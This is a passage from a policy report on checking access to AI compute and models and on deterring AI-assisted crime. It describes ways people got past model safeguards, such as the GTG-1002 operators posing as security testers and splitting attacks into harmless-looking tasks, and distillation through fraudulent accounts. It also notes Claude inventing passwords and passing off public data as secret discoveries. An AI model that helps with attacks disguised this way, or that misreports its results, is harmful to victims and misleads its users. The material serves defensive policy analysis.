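Of the two other bills in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so Trump could not allow them during that time as he did with the H200. The Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The equipment maker ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and a late change to the bill would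 let it continue servicing restricted machines there with American permission. If the allies agreed, Chinese chipmakers would find it harder to expand in response to a ban on imported chips, because their factories still need foreign machines.

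## Checking who rents computing power and who uses, copies or steals models

A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips can still rent them in another country and use them over the internet. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. States and criminals can also misuse, copy or steal a model that someone else has built. In most of these cases a private company controls the computers or the model, and governments increasingly want that company to check who its customers are.

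### Rented chips

Know-your-customer checks come from banking. A bank has to establish who a customer is, who owns it if it is a company, and sometimes where the money comes from. A cloud company can ask the same questions, and a stricter check also covers what the customer wants to compute. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify who was training AI models on their servers. Shah and Feldman (2026) call that proposal "effectively dead" in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*.

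The department released a different rule on 16 November 2026, which deals with data centres abroad and works through the chips inside them. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's score in these units is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 manages about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 15,840, so the threshold is

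12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

OpenAI had more than 2,000 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. The rule therefore applies to projects far below the frontier, but not to small customers.

The legal meaning of "know" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers have to ask whether a data centre's customers belong to companies from the listed countries. If the data centre won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also applies when a covered company works through an intermediary, for example when a firm in Singapore trains a model for a Chinese company. It can apply to chips already in place if their operator later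 starts renting them to a covered customer. Operators who were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

An evasive customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of 20 operators, for a total of 14,000. A training run across all 20 would probably need a licence, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres that share a workload, but each operator would see only a customer below the threshold. The check also tells the operator little about a customer's intentions, because it concerns nationality and ownership. A doomsday cult based in an allied country would pass it. And because the rule works through exports, it does not replace the abandoned 2024 proposal for cloud companies inside the United States.

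Congress may go further. A bipartisan bill to limit China's remote access to Nvidia chips was pending in October, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). A statute would last longer than a departmental rule, which the next administration can withdraw. The November rule, for example, repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued less than two years earlier.

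### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

The best-known accusation of remote access is against Moonshot AI, a Beijing company whose Kimi K3 model came close to the leading American models in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, wrote on 22 July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to the Blackwell family, which Chinese companies may not buy. The Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded" (AsiaOne, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). Nvidia's chief executive also disagreed with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Moonshot had not responded to the chip allegation by October.

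Kratsios published no evidence, as Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) pointed out. Even if he is right, renting the chips in Thailand may have been lawful in July, since the November rule was meant to cover such rentals. That argument would not apply to buying the servers.

Later reporting makes it plausible that Moonshot relies heavily on foreign chips, but does not confirm the Thai story. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas providers, according to the Reuters report, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal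 for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre and is looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies. These accounts are early and mostly anonymous, but they suggest that the rule is changing what customers and data centres are willing to do.

It also creates problems for people who have nothing to do with China. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, though American companies are exempt but must file monthly reports. The Business Times adds that Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. A Malaysian hospital or university may have to wait for chips because of what other tenants in Johor have done.

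### How developers watch for misuse

A company that hosts a model usually starts with classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of abuse. They use little enough computing power to run on everything, but serious abuse is rare, so most of their alarms are false. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is part of an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. In 100 million conversations, it would flag 950 attacks and about 100,000 innocent conversations. If the company banned everyone it flagged, it would ban roughly a hundred innocent people for each attacker.

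Investigators can learn more from whole accounts than from single requests. If a classifier flags 10% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of an innocent user's, 200 requests would produce an average of 20 flags for the attacker and 0.2 for the innocent user. Payment details, internet addresses and the timing of requests can then link accounts made to look unrelated. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a thief's request for a persuasive email looks the same as a marketer's, because the company can review months of requests even if the model has access to only one.

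A professional security tester would be flagged as often as a criminal hacker, though. Developers therefore use tiered access, in which vetted users get help that the model refuses to everyone else. This gives fraudsters a reason to pose as vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), fraudsters most often set up accounts through programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and the company has tightened its checks on those programmes.

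In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Its operators told Claude they were doing defensive testing for a security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

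Several outside security researchers doubted this account. Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could check. Some also doubted the claimed degree of autonomy because they had found such tools unreliable. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret it had discovered.

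The later cases are better documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. Its operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. They had AI agents test their malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic names the malware this time, and Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods, taking over hotel Wi-Fi systems, in July.

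Criminals used Claude for extortion. Anthropic believes they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. In one operation they collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. They also stole a customer's API key, the password that lets a company's software use a model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. An identity check would not have helped, because the account belonged to a genuine customer.

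Threat reports like these show that abuse happens and that developers catch some of it. They can't show what share developers catch, because nobody counts the cases they miss. Anthropic picks the cases it publishes and says they are not typical. It found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. The company credits its safeguards, but Fable was also new, and Anthropic would have reported the same result if other attackers had escaped notice.

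### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, the copier adjusts its own model's weights to make the strong model's answers more probable. In mathematical terms it minimises

loss = −average of log P(answer | question)

where P is the probability that the copier's model gives to the strong model's answer. The loss is high when the copy would have been unlikely to answer the same way. The copier can also ask the strong model to write out its reasoning, which teaches the copy intermediate steps as well as conclusions, or to grade the copy's own answers, so that training rewards those with high marks.

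AI companies routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones. The dispute is over secretly using a competitor's model this way. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

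Anthropic then accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account's usage would have done little to stop it. Anthropic instead has to notice that thousands of accounts are sending variations of the same question. By September it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation.

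*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that supplies many of the accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so intermediaries there sell access through chains of accounts, often for 70 to 90% less than the official price. They forge identity documents, and when a developer requires a live face check, they recruit people in poor countries to sit for it. Their customers include professors, students and hobbyists. Some intermediaries also sell records of their customers' conversations to model makers, so a Chinese developer can obtain training data without opening an account.

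The American government has taken up the companies' complaints. In the same post that mentioned Thailand, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that could switch quickly between methods of access. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Others doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities because the two models launched so close together (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

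These objections are strong against the specific claim about Fable but weaker against the broader claim that Moonshot distils American models, because Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. However, Anthropic competes with Moonshot and has not released the data for others to check.

In the Reuters report, a person familiar with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, said that better defences against distillation had helped to delay its next flagship model, which it had planned for November. A source said that the defences had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If these accounts are right, the defences work better than Uren expected, but when one developer blocks distillation, some of it moves to other developers' models.

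Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that American anti-distillation defences interfere with post-training, which refines an existing model, so they delay smaller updates first. He said American limits on rented computing power affect pretraining, the much larger training run that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities that the developer never offered to customers. The developer can change its passwords and fire the employee responsible, but it can't get the model back. Anyone with one copy can make a hundred and hide them in different countries, so even if police seized the thief's computers, they couldn't be sure they had found every copy.

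Large model files take longer to steal, which helps defenders somewhat. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and at one byte each they take up 2.8 terabytes. A thief could send that much over a line of one gigabit per second in about six hours. If the developer limited the connection out of its secure network to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 26 days, giving a monitoring team much longer to notice it. Compression would shorten both times.

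Shah and Feldman worry about thieves who steal models through physical access to servers, without using the network. Many data centres rent space to several companies in the same building, so an American developer's servers may stand inches from those of a Chinese tenant. A technician with regular access could plant a listening device or swap a component. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required separate servers for some weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule repealed it along with the export control on weights.

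*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, proposed five security levels that have become the usual standard for defences. Each level describes the attacker that a developer can probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
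| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

A developer at level 3 might keep out ShinyHunters but not a determined Russian or Chinese intelligence service. The RAND researchers thought companies would need government help to reach level 5. The ten priorities that Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked as most important include two technical measures, confidential computing and a tamper-proof weight module. Confidential computing keeps data protected inside special hardware while a chip works on it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read the data. A tamper-proof weight module would hold the weights in a sealed device.

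The experts ranked a national deterrence strategy above both, as the top priority. The government would declare in advance how it means to respond when another state steals or sabotages AI assets. The agenda dates from July 2026 and is based on the views of just over 20 leaders in industry, government and research. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and would profit from some of the other recommendations, but has less to gain from the deterrence strategy.

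A declared penalty is meant to make a thief think punishment is more likely. Suppose an intelligence service expects half of thefts to be discovered, investigators to identify the culprit in 80% of those cases, and the American government to punish 10% of the culprits identified. The chance of punishment is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 4%, so the penalty has to be 25 times the expected gain to deter the theft. If declaring the penalty raised the last figure to 50%, the chance would be 20% and the penalty would need to be five times the gain, which is still enormous for a model that cost billions. Even if the threat were credible, preventing theft would therefore depend mostly on better security.

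Recent events give mixed evidence of whether the United States will punish the theft of AI secrets. On 19 October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of trade secrets about Google's AI. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), this was only the second use of the underlying law and the first against Chinese entities. China denied the theft and a week later proposed a similar power to punish foreigners who steal Chinese secrets. In June, however, the US administration had dropped a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A foreign intelligence service could reasonably conclude that Washington punishes theft when relations with China allow it.

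### Open-weight models and the time that access controls buy

No provider can watch or ban people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. Moonshot announced K3 as such a model and planned to release its full weights on 27 July 2026. Its 2.8 terabytes of weights need at least 35 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. But even a Chinese company could rent enough chips to run about 20 copies without reaching the threshold of the November rule, and smaller open-weight models run on a single computer. If the government lowered the threshold enough to cover such rentals, the rule would also cover a great many start-ups and university laboratories.

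Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. This lag limits what access controls can achieve. If a developer reserves a new hacking capability for vetted defenders, attackers will probably be able to download something comparable within about half a year. A hospital that needs six months to replace a vulnerable system would finish just in time if the lag were seven months, but not if it were four.

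The true lag may be somewhat longer. The US State Department argued in a cable that distilled models match the originals on selected tests but not in overall performance. The department was making a case against Chinese developers, but test scores do tend to overstate the ability of models trained for those tests.

Controls on the other routes could also lengthen the lag between open-weight models and the frontier. Suppose an open-weight developer releases a model every six months, and each model is one month behind the frontier on the day of its release. The developer is then seven months behind just before its next release, and four months behind on average. If it could release only once a year, the average would rise to seven months. The effect on the best open-weight model would be smaller, because other developers would release models in between. Chan expects the gap between Chinese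 and American models to widen in the near term, and China's industry to then become less vulnerable to such restrictions as it adapts to its own chips.

Governments have to weigh this gain of some months against the loss of privacy. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers from the data that accompanied their requests. The same records could identify a dissident or a journalist's source if a government demanded them or a hacker stole them. People also tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles. Requiring a passport to use any chatbot would burden more than a billion people, and a determined attacker could still buy a false identity on the grey market or steal a customer's key.

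Checks on large rentals are easier to justify, since few customers rent more than 758 H100s and those who do are mostly companies. Vetting people who want access to the most dangerous capabilities also affects relatively few, and a developer can stop once open-weight models catch up. Semafor's technology editor, like Narayanan and Kapoor, would rather harden defences, arguing in *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that nobody can stop software at the border. Hardening takes time, however, and restricting access for a few months helps only if defenders use those months to fix their systems.

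## Deterring criminals and terrorist groups through the law

Someone who gets past those checks and misuses an AI model still risks criminal punishment. Deliberately spreading a disease or shutting down a hospital's computers is a serious crime almost everywhere. Legislatures can try to deter such acts by lengthening sentences, or by funding more police and investigators to catch a larger share of offenders. Criminologists have compared these options for decades, but mostly by studying robbers, drug dealers and people who carry guns illegally.

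### Why the chance of arrest matters more than the sentence

In *Deterrence*, a review for economists, the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013) found consistent evidence that more police, or better deployed police, deter crime. Lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. A later chapter by Nagin, also called *Deterrence*, states the finding more narrowly. Punishment requires an arrest, charges, a conviction and a sentence, but nearly all the evidence on the certainty of punishment concerns arrest. It therefore doesn't support laws that make prison mandatory after a conviction.

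Nagin finds five studies of imprisonment convincing. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two convictions for serious crimes faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Police arrested them about 20% less often than similar people with one such conviction, but the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Two studies followed young people past the age at which adult courts start to try them and found no convincing drop in offending. However, in a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines.

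When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply. Fraud, which depends less on whether police are on the street, changed less. Nagin thinks that police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence discourages people from attempting it, and that better investigation afterward probably doesn't raise the risk of arrest much. His finding is harder to apply to AI-assisted crime, because police on patrol can't see someone hacking from a computer or growing bacteria in a spare room. The closest equivalent to a sentinel is a company that monitors the use of its own model.

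In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2025) also ranks the likelihood of punishment first, then its speed, then its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, because a person who expects to go to prison may reasonably want to get it over with.

Nobody has comparable evidence on mass attacks, because they are too rare. If a country suffers one every ten years on average, it has a 37% chance of going a decade without one even if its laws deter nobody. A decade without an attack after a change in the law would therefore be weak evidence that the change deterred anyone.

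### How often cybercrime leads to arrest

AI already helps people commit cybercrime, which is common enough that researchers can estimate how often it leads to arrest or prosecution. In 2018 the American think tank Third Way estimated that 0.3% of cyber incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. Third Way's *A roadmap to strengthen US cyber enforcement* adds that the true rate is probably lower, since many victims never report the crime. ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019* gives a similar rate for Britain, where 17,600 reported cases led to 57 prosecutions, or 0.3%.

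No newer American arrest rate appears to exist. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the United States lacks comprehensive data on cybercrime. In *Report calls for creation of national information clearinghouse for cybercrime data* (2025), the National Academies urged the FBI to adopt a common classification of offences, without which police forces can't combine their figures.

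In Britain, the number of prosecuted hacking offences in recent years was roughly 0.6% of the number of reported cybercrimes. A ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks Parliament, gives 992 prosecuted offences under the Computer Misuse Act, the main law against hacking, between April 2020 and March 2025. Bridewell's *UK Public Cyber Crime Incidents Rise 37% Over Five Years* (2026) counts more than 161,000 cybercrimes reported to the national reporting centre between 2021 and 2025. The periods don't quite match, and one defendant can account for several offences, so this is weak evidence that enforcement has improved since 2019.

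The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* reports that 12% of offences involving a firearm ended in a charge or summons by the end of the year, about 20 times the rate for computer misuse. The journalist Graham Turner cites the official crime survey's estimate that victims report only about one in 14 computer misuse offences to the police. Counting unreported offences would lower the share of computer misuse that ends in prosecution to 0.04%.

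At Third Way's rate, the expected sentence for an offence that carries ten years in prison is

0.3% × 3,650 days ≈ 11 days

Doubling the sentence adds another 11 days. But so does doubling the chance of arrest, so this simple sum can't explain why certainty deters more. One explanation is that people care less about the distant future, and the second decade of a sentence is a long way off. Another is that arrest hurts in itself, because the offender may lose a job, friends and reputation whatever the court decides. Both can go into the formula:

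expected cost = chance of arrest × [A + (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r]

Here T is the sentence in years, r is the rate at which the offender discounts the future, and A is the harm from the arrest itself, measured in years of prison. The last column below uses illustrative values of 10% a year for r and two years for A.

| Policy | Chance of arrest | Sentence | Simple expected sentence | Expected cost with discounting and harm from arrest |
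|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3% | 10 years | 11 days | 9 days |
| Double the sentence | 0.3% | 20 years | 22 days | 12 days |
| Double the chance of arrest | 0.6% | 10 years | 22 days | 18 days |

All these figures are per offence, and prolific criminals commit many offences. If each offence carries an independent 0.3% risk of arrest, someone who commits 500 has a 78% chance of being arrested at least once. The risk also varies greatly between criminals. If nine-tenths of attacks came from places where police can't arrest anyone, the attackers there would have an expected sentence of zero, however severe the legal penalty, while everyone else would face a 3% risk per offence and an expected sentence of 110 days.

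### Gangs that the police can reach

Most well-known convictions are of people in countries that cooperate with American police. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* lists several, including a member of the hacking group Scattered Spider who was sentenced to ten years in August 2025 and a ransomware negotiator who was sentenced to eight and a half years in May 2026 after Georgia extradited him. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Courts have mostly convicted the gangs' affiliates and middle ranks, not their leaders.

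Cameron Wagenius was easier for the law to reach than most hackers because he was a serving American soldier. He helped steal the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers, boasted about it on criminal forums and tried to extort the companies he had hacked. In September 2026 a federal court sentenced him to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme*, 2026). Prosecutors say he had help from Kenneth Schuchman, who had pleaded guilty in 2019 to running a network of hijacked devices (Krebs, *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions*, 2026). If they are right, the earlier conviction did not deter Schuchman. That would fit Nagin's finding that imprisonment, compared with milder penalties, either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it.

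Governments can also freeze criminals' proceeds. In 2025 the FBI froze $679 million after quick reports from victims, but this was only about 3% of the $20.87 billion in losses reported that year. Victims can make extortion less profitable by refusing to pay, though refusing can harm them. *To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues) describes how Colorado's transport department refused a ransom of about $27,000 in 2018 and then lost the use of 150 servers.

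The threat of police attention may once have deterred gangs from the worst crimes. In *Tracking the unseen*, Doyle and Moschetta (2026) write that cybercriminals used to avoid causing death or injury for this reason, but that attacks that shut down services such as hospitals have become common. They link this change to a market in which skilled criminals sell tools and services to less skilled ones.

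Police in Boston once tried to restore a similar restraint among youth gangs. They told members that if anyone in a gang committed serious violence, the whole gang would face every available penalty, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Other American cities copied the programme. Nagin reports that evaluations of these programmes varied, and that in one well-publicised case modest estimates replaced the very large effects first claimed. A government could similarly warn ransomware gangs against attacking hospitals or using AI to make weapons, but the gangs would have to believe that the police could find them.

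### Gangs with a protector

American prosecutors accuse Dmitry Khoroshev of running the ransomware group LockBit, which extorted more than $500 million from over 2,500 victims. He is probably in Russia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States and whose constitution forbids handing over its own citizens. His 2024 indictment may keep him from travelling, but it is unlikely to put him in prison.

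Attackers consider these borders when planning attacks. Ken Bagnall, who runs the security company Silent Push, told TechTarget that they choose targets and methods largely based on whether prosecution would be difficult. This supports the view that certainty of punishment matters, but it also means that stricter enforcement in one country can move crime elsewhere instead of preventing it.

Police can still damage what such gangs own abroad. In February 2024 an operation in ten countries took down LockBit's servers, and ransom payments to the group fell by 79% in the following months. But rivals and successors soon took its place. Researchers counted 138 ransomware groups with new victims in 2025, up from 98 the year before. The police action seems to have hurt LockBit without deterring other people from taking up ransomware. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *CCBN 2026 summary* (2026)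 calls for hosting companies to check the customers who rent their servers, which would make it harder for a gang to start again.

Sanctions also reduce gangs' income, because an American victim who pays a sanctioned gang may break the law. Another option is to put pressure on governments that shelter criminals, as an American executive order of March 2026 directs the State Department to do over cybercrime. Such pressure worked against a terrorist group in 1998, when Turkey massed troops on its border with Syria and demanded that Syria stop sheltering the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Syria expelled the group's leader, and Turkey captured him in Kenya a few months later. But Syria was far weaker than Turkey. No government will threaten to invade Russia over ransomware, and North Korea itself profits from cybercrime. Its hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025,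 and United Nations experts estimate that such thefts pay for about 40% of its weapons development.

### Terrorist groups with something to lose

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration declared that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva disagree in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), which answers three common objections: that terrorists are irrational, that they care about nothing a state can threaten, and that nobody knows where to find them.

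Deterrence requires only that people give some weight to costs and benefits, and most terrorist groups do choose their methods to advance their aims. A large attack also involves many people besides the one who carries it out. Financiers, suppliers and state sponsors often have money, families or territory, and may be less committed to the cause. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore want governments to threaten these people, and to do so early in the preparations. At each stage, the threat works if

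chance of detection × penalty > chance that the plot will succeed × value of success

Suppose that success is worth 100 to a plotter. Early on, the plot has a 5% chance of succeeding and police have a 10% chance of detecting it, so a penalty of more than 50 is enough to deter the plotter. On the day of the attack, both chances might be 80%, and the penalty would have to exceed 100. The early penalty can therefore be milder, even though detection is much less likely. But if a capable AI model raised the early chance of success from 5% to 20%, the early penalty would have to exceed 200, which is more than the penalty needed on the day of the attack.

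Groups whose members don't fear prison or death may still be deterred by threats to their cause. Many care most about a local conflict, in which a distant power can help or hinder them. Deterring them this way requires an offer as well as a threat. Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its political aims, and could withdraw the concessions if it worked with al-Qaeda.

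Later events gave less support to their example of Hezbollah. In 1996 the Lebanese group agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged the agreement generally successful, but a few months after they published, Hezbollah and Israel were at war and Hezbollah was firing rockets at Israeli cities. The years of restraint were valuable, but a government that relied on such restraint to prevent an attack with a pathogen would need it to last indefinitely.

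A state that can't pursue every group could promise to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous, so that each has a reason to be less violent than the others. The Boston police relied on similar logic. Such a promise might discourage a group from being the first to seek a biological weapon with an AI model's help, especially if the group claims to fight for a population that the disease would also kill.

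### People who are willing to die

Trager and Zagorcheva accept that some groups cannot be deterred, because they will take any risk and want nothing a state could concede. They say that, for the United States, only parts of al-Qaeda fit this description. They also warn that such a group may go quiet while it prepares a larger attack, and that a government may mistake the lull for successful deterrence.

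This optimism depends on terrorists working in groups. If AI can replace the expert adviser and some of the helpers, a plot will involve fewer people who could be deterred or recruited as informants. The remaining threat is the lone attacker, perhaps one of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who has no cause to protect and no sponsor that governments could threaten.

Making success unlikely still helps against such people, but not always, because a determined attacker may accept a low chance of success for a spectacular result. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were less well protected than targets elsewhere. But in 2006 its plotters tried to bring down airliners with liquid explosives, even though aircraft were among the best protected targets in the world.

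The other hope is that somebody notices a plot in time to stop it. Michail Chkhikvishvili, the Georgian leader of a neo-Nazi group, tried to recruit an undercover FBI employee to dress as Santa Claus and hand out poisoned sweets to children, and sent manuals on making ricin and other poisons. WTOP News' *Neo-Nazi leader gets 15 years for recruiting violent attacks* (2026) reports that police arrested him in Moldova on an international warrant. But prosecutors said his group's propaganda also appeared to have inspired killings, including a school shooting in Nashville.

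AI companies can sometimes notice criminal plans too. Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend and then himself. The threat of a long prison sentence does little to deter someone who expects to die. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the conversations to the local sheriff, and deputies arrested him in May 2026 (IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*). The attack never happened, though nobody can know whether he would have carried it out. OpenAI could report him only because he used a hosted service.

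### Who did it, when an agent did the work

Investigators have to connect an attack to a computer, the computer to a person, and the person to an intention. AI agents make each of these steps harder. Analysts often recognise a hacking group by its working hours, spelling mistakes or coding habits, but an agent works through the night, and attackers who use the same model may produce very similar code.

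If criminal groups use the same AI model, their attacks could become harder to tell apart. Suppose that five groups are equally likely suspects, and that a certain quirk appears in 60% of one group's attacks and 5% of the others'. By Bayes' rule, finding the quirk raises the probability that this group is responsible from 20% to 75%. If all five then use the same model, and the quirk appears in 50% of the others' attacks and still in 60% of this group's, finding it raises the probability only to 23%.

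Speed makes these crimes even harder to prosecute. The thefts that Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters took about a day and a half. Governments' requests to each other for legal help often take so long that the digital evidence is gone by the time they succeed. Many victims also keep too few records to support a prosecution.

An agent on a hosted model leaves a detailed written record of what its user asked for, and police can get that record from the company with a court order. The record can mislead them if the attacker used a customer's stolen key, as in the ShinyHunters case. With an open-weight model, the record exists only on the attacker's own machine, so police have to find a suspect before they can read it.

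Intent may be the hardest part to prove. The hackers in Anthropic's GTG-1002 case told Claude that they were testing defences, and a defendant could tell a jury the same thing. An agent may also do something that its user never asked for. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company responsible was known, but there was no criminal intent.

### Old charges for new methods

In August 2026, American courts sentenced two men who had discussed their crimes with ChatGPT. Neither case involved mass harm, and prosecutors in both used laws written long before chatbots existed.

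Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a communications device. The charges carried up to 25 years in prison. The judge gave him eight years' probation and did not enter a formal conviction. An early arrest can save a life, but it also leaves prosecutors with less serious crimes to charge.

Deron Lewis-Payne robbed a bank in Omaha at gunpoint in February 2026 and took about $9,175. Before the robbery, he had asked ChatGPT about police response times, how to repair a handgun and how to get ammunition despite an earlier felony conviction. Investigators identified him from security cameras and his car, and they found the ChatGPT searches on his phone. According to Pulse Nigeria's *American man uses ChatGPT to plan bank robbery*, he was sentenced to 37 months for bank robbery and 84 for brandishing a firearm. He went ahead with the robbery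 even though he had thought about how quickly the police might come, which is the kind of risk that Nagin expects to matter.

Existing law would also cover most attempts at mass harm. American law allows life imprisonment for developing or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, and for attempting or conspiring to do so. A similar statute restricts chemical weapons. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access and intentional damage to computers, with up to life in prison if an attacker knowingly or recklessly causes a death. These laws apply whether or not the offender used AI. Raising the maximum penalty for AI-assisted attacks would add little, since the heaviest sentences are already available.

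The gaps in the law concern conduct surrounding an attack. Asking a chatbot how to grow a pathogen is generally not a crime in the United States unless it forms part of an attempt or a conspiracy. Britain makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. This lets police act earlier, but it also puts curious students and journalists at some legal risk.

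American law punishes people who distribute instructions for making bombs or weapons of mass destruction if they intend the instructions to be used for a violent crime, or know that the recipient intends to use them for one. Chkhikvishvili pleaded guilty to distributing such information. Congress added the requirement of intent or knowledge to Feinstein's original proposal, and it would normally protect someone who publishes an open-weight model for anyone to use. The computer crime laws have a similar limit. They were written for people who mean to break into computers, and may not cover an operator whose AI agent breaks into one after careless instructions.

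International cooperation against cybercrime also has gaps. The main treaty, the Budapest Convention, has more than 80 parties, but Russia and China are not among them. The United Nations adopted a wider convention in December 2024. By the middle of 2026, it had 74 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect.

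## Government powers over AI developers at home

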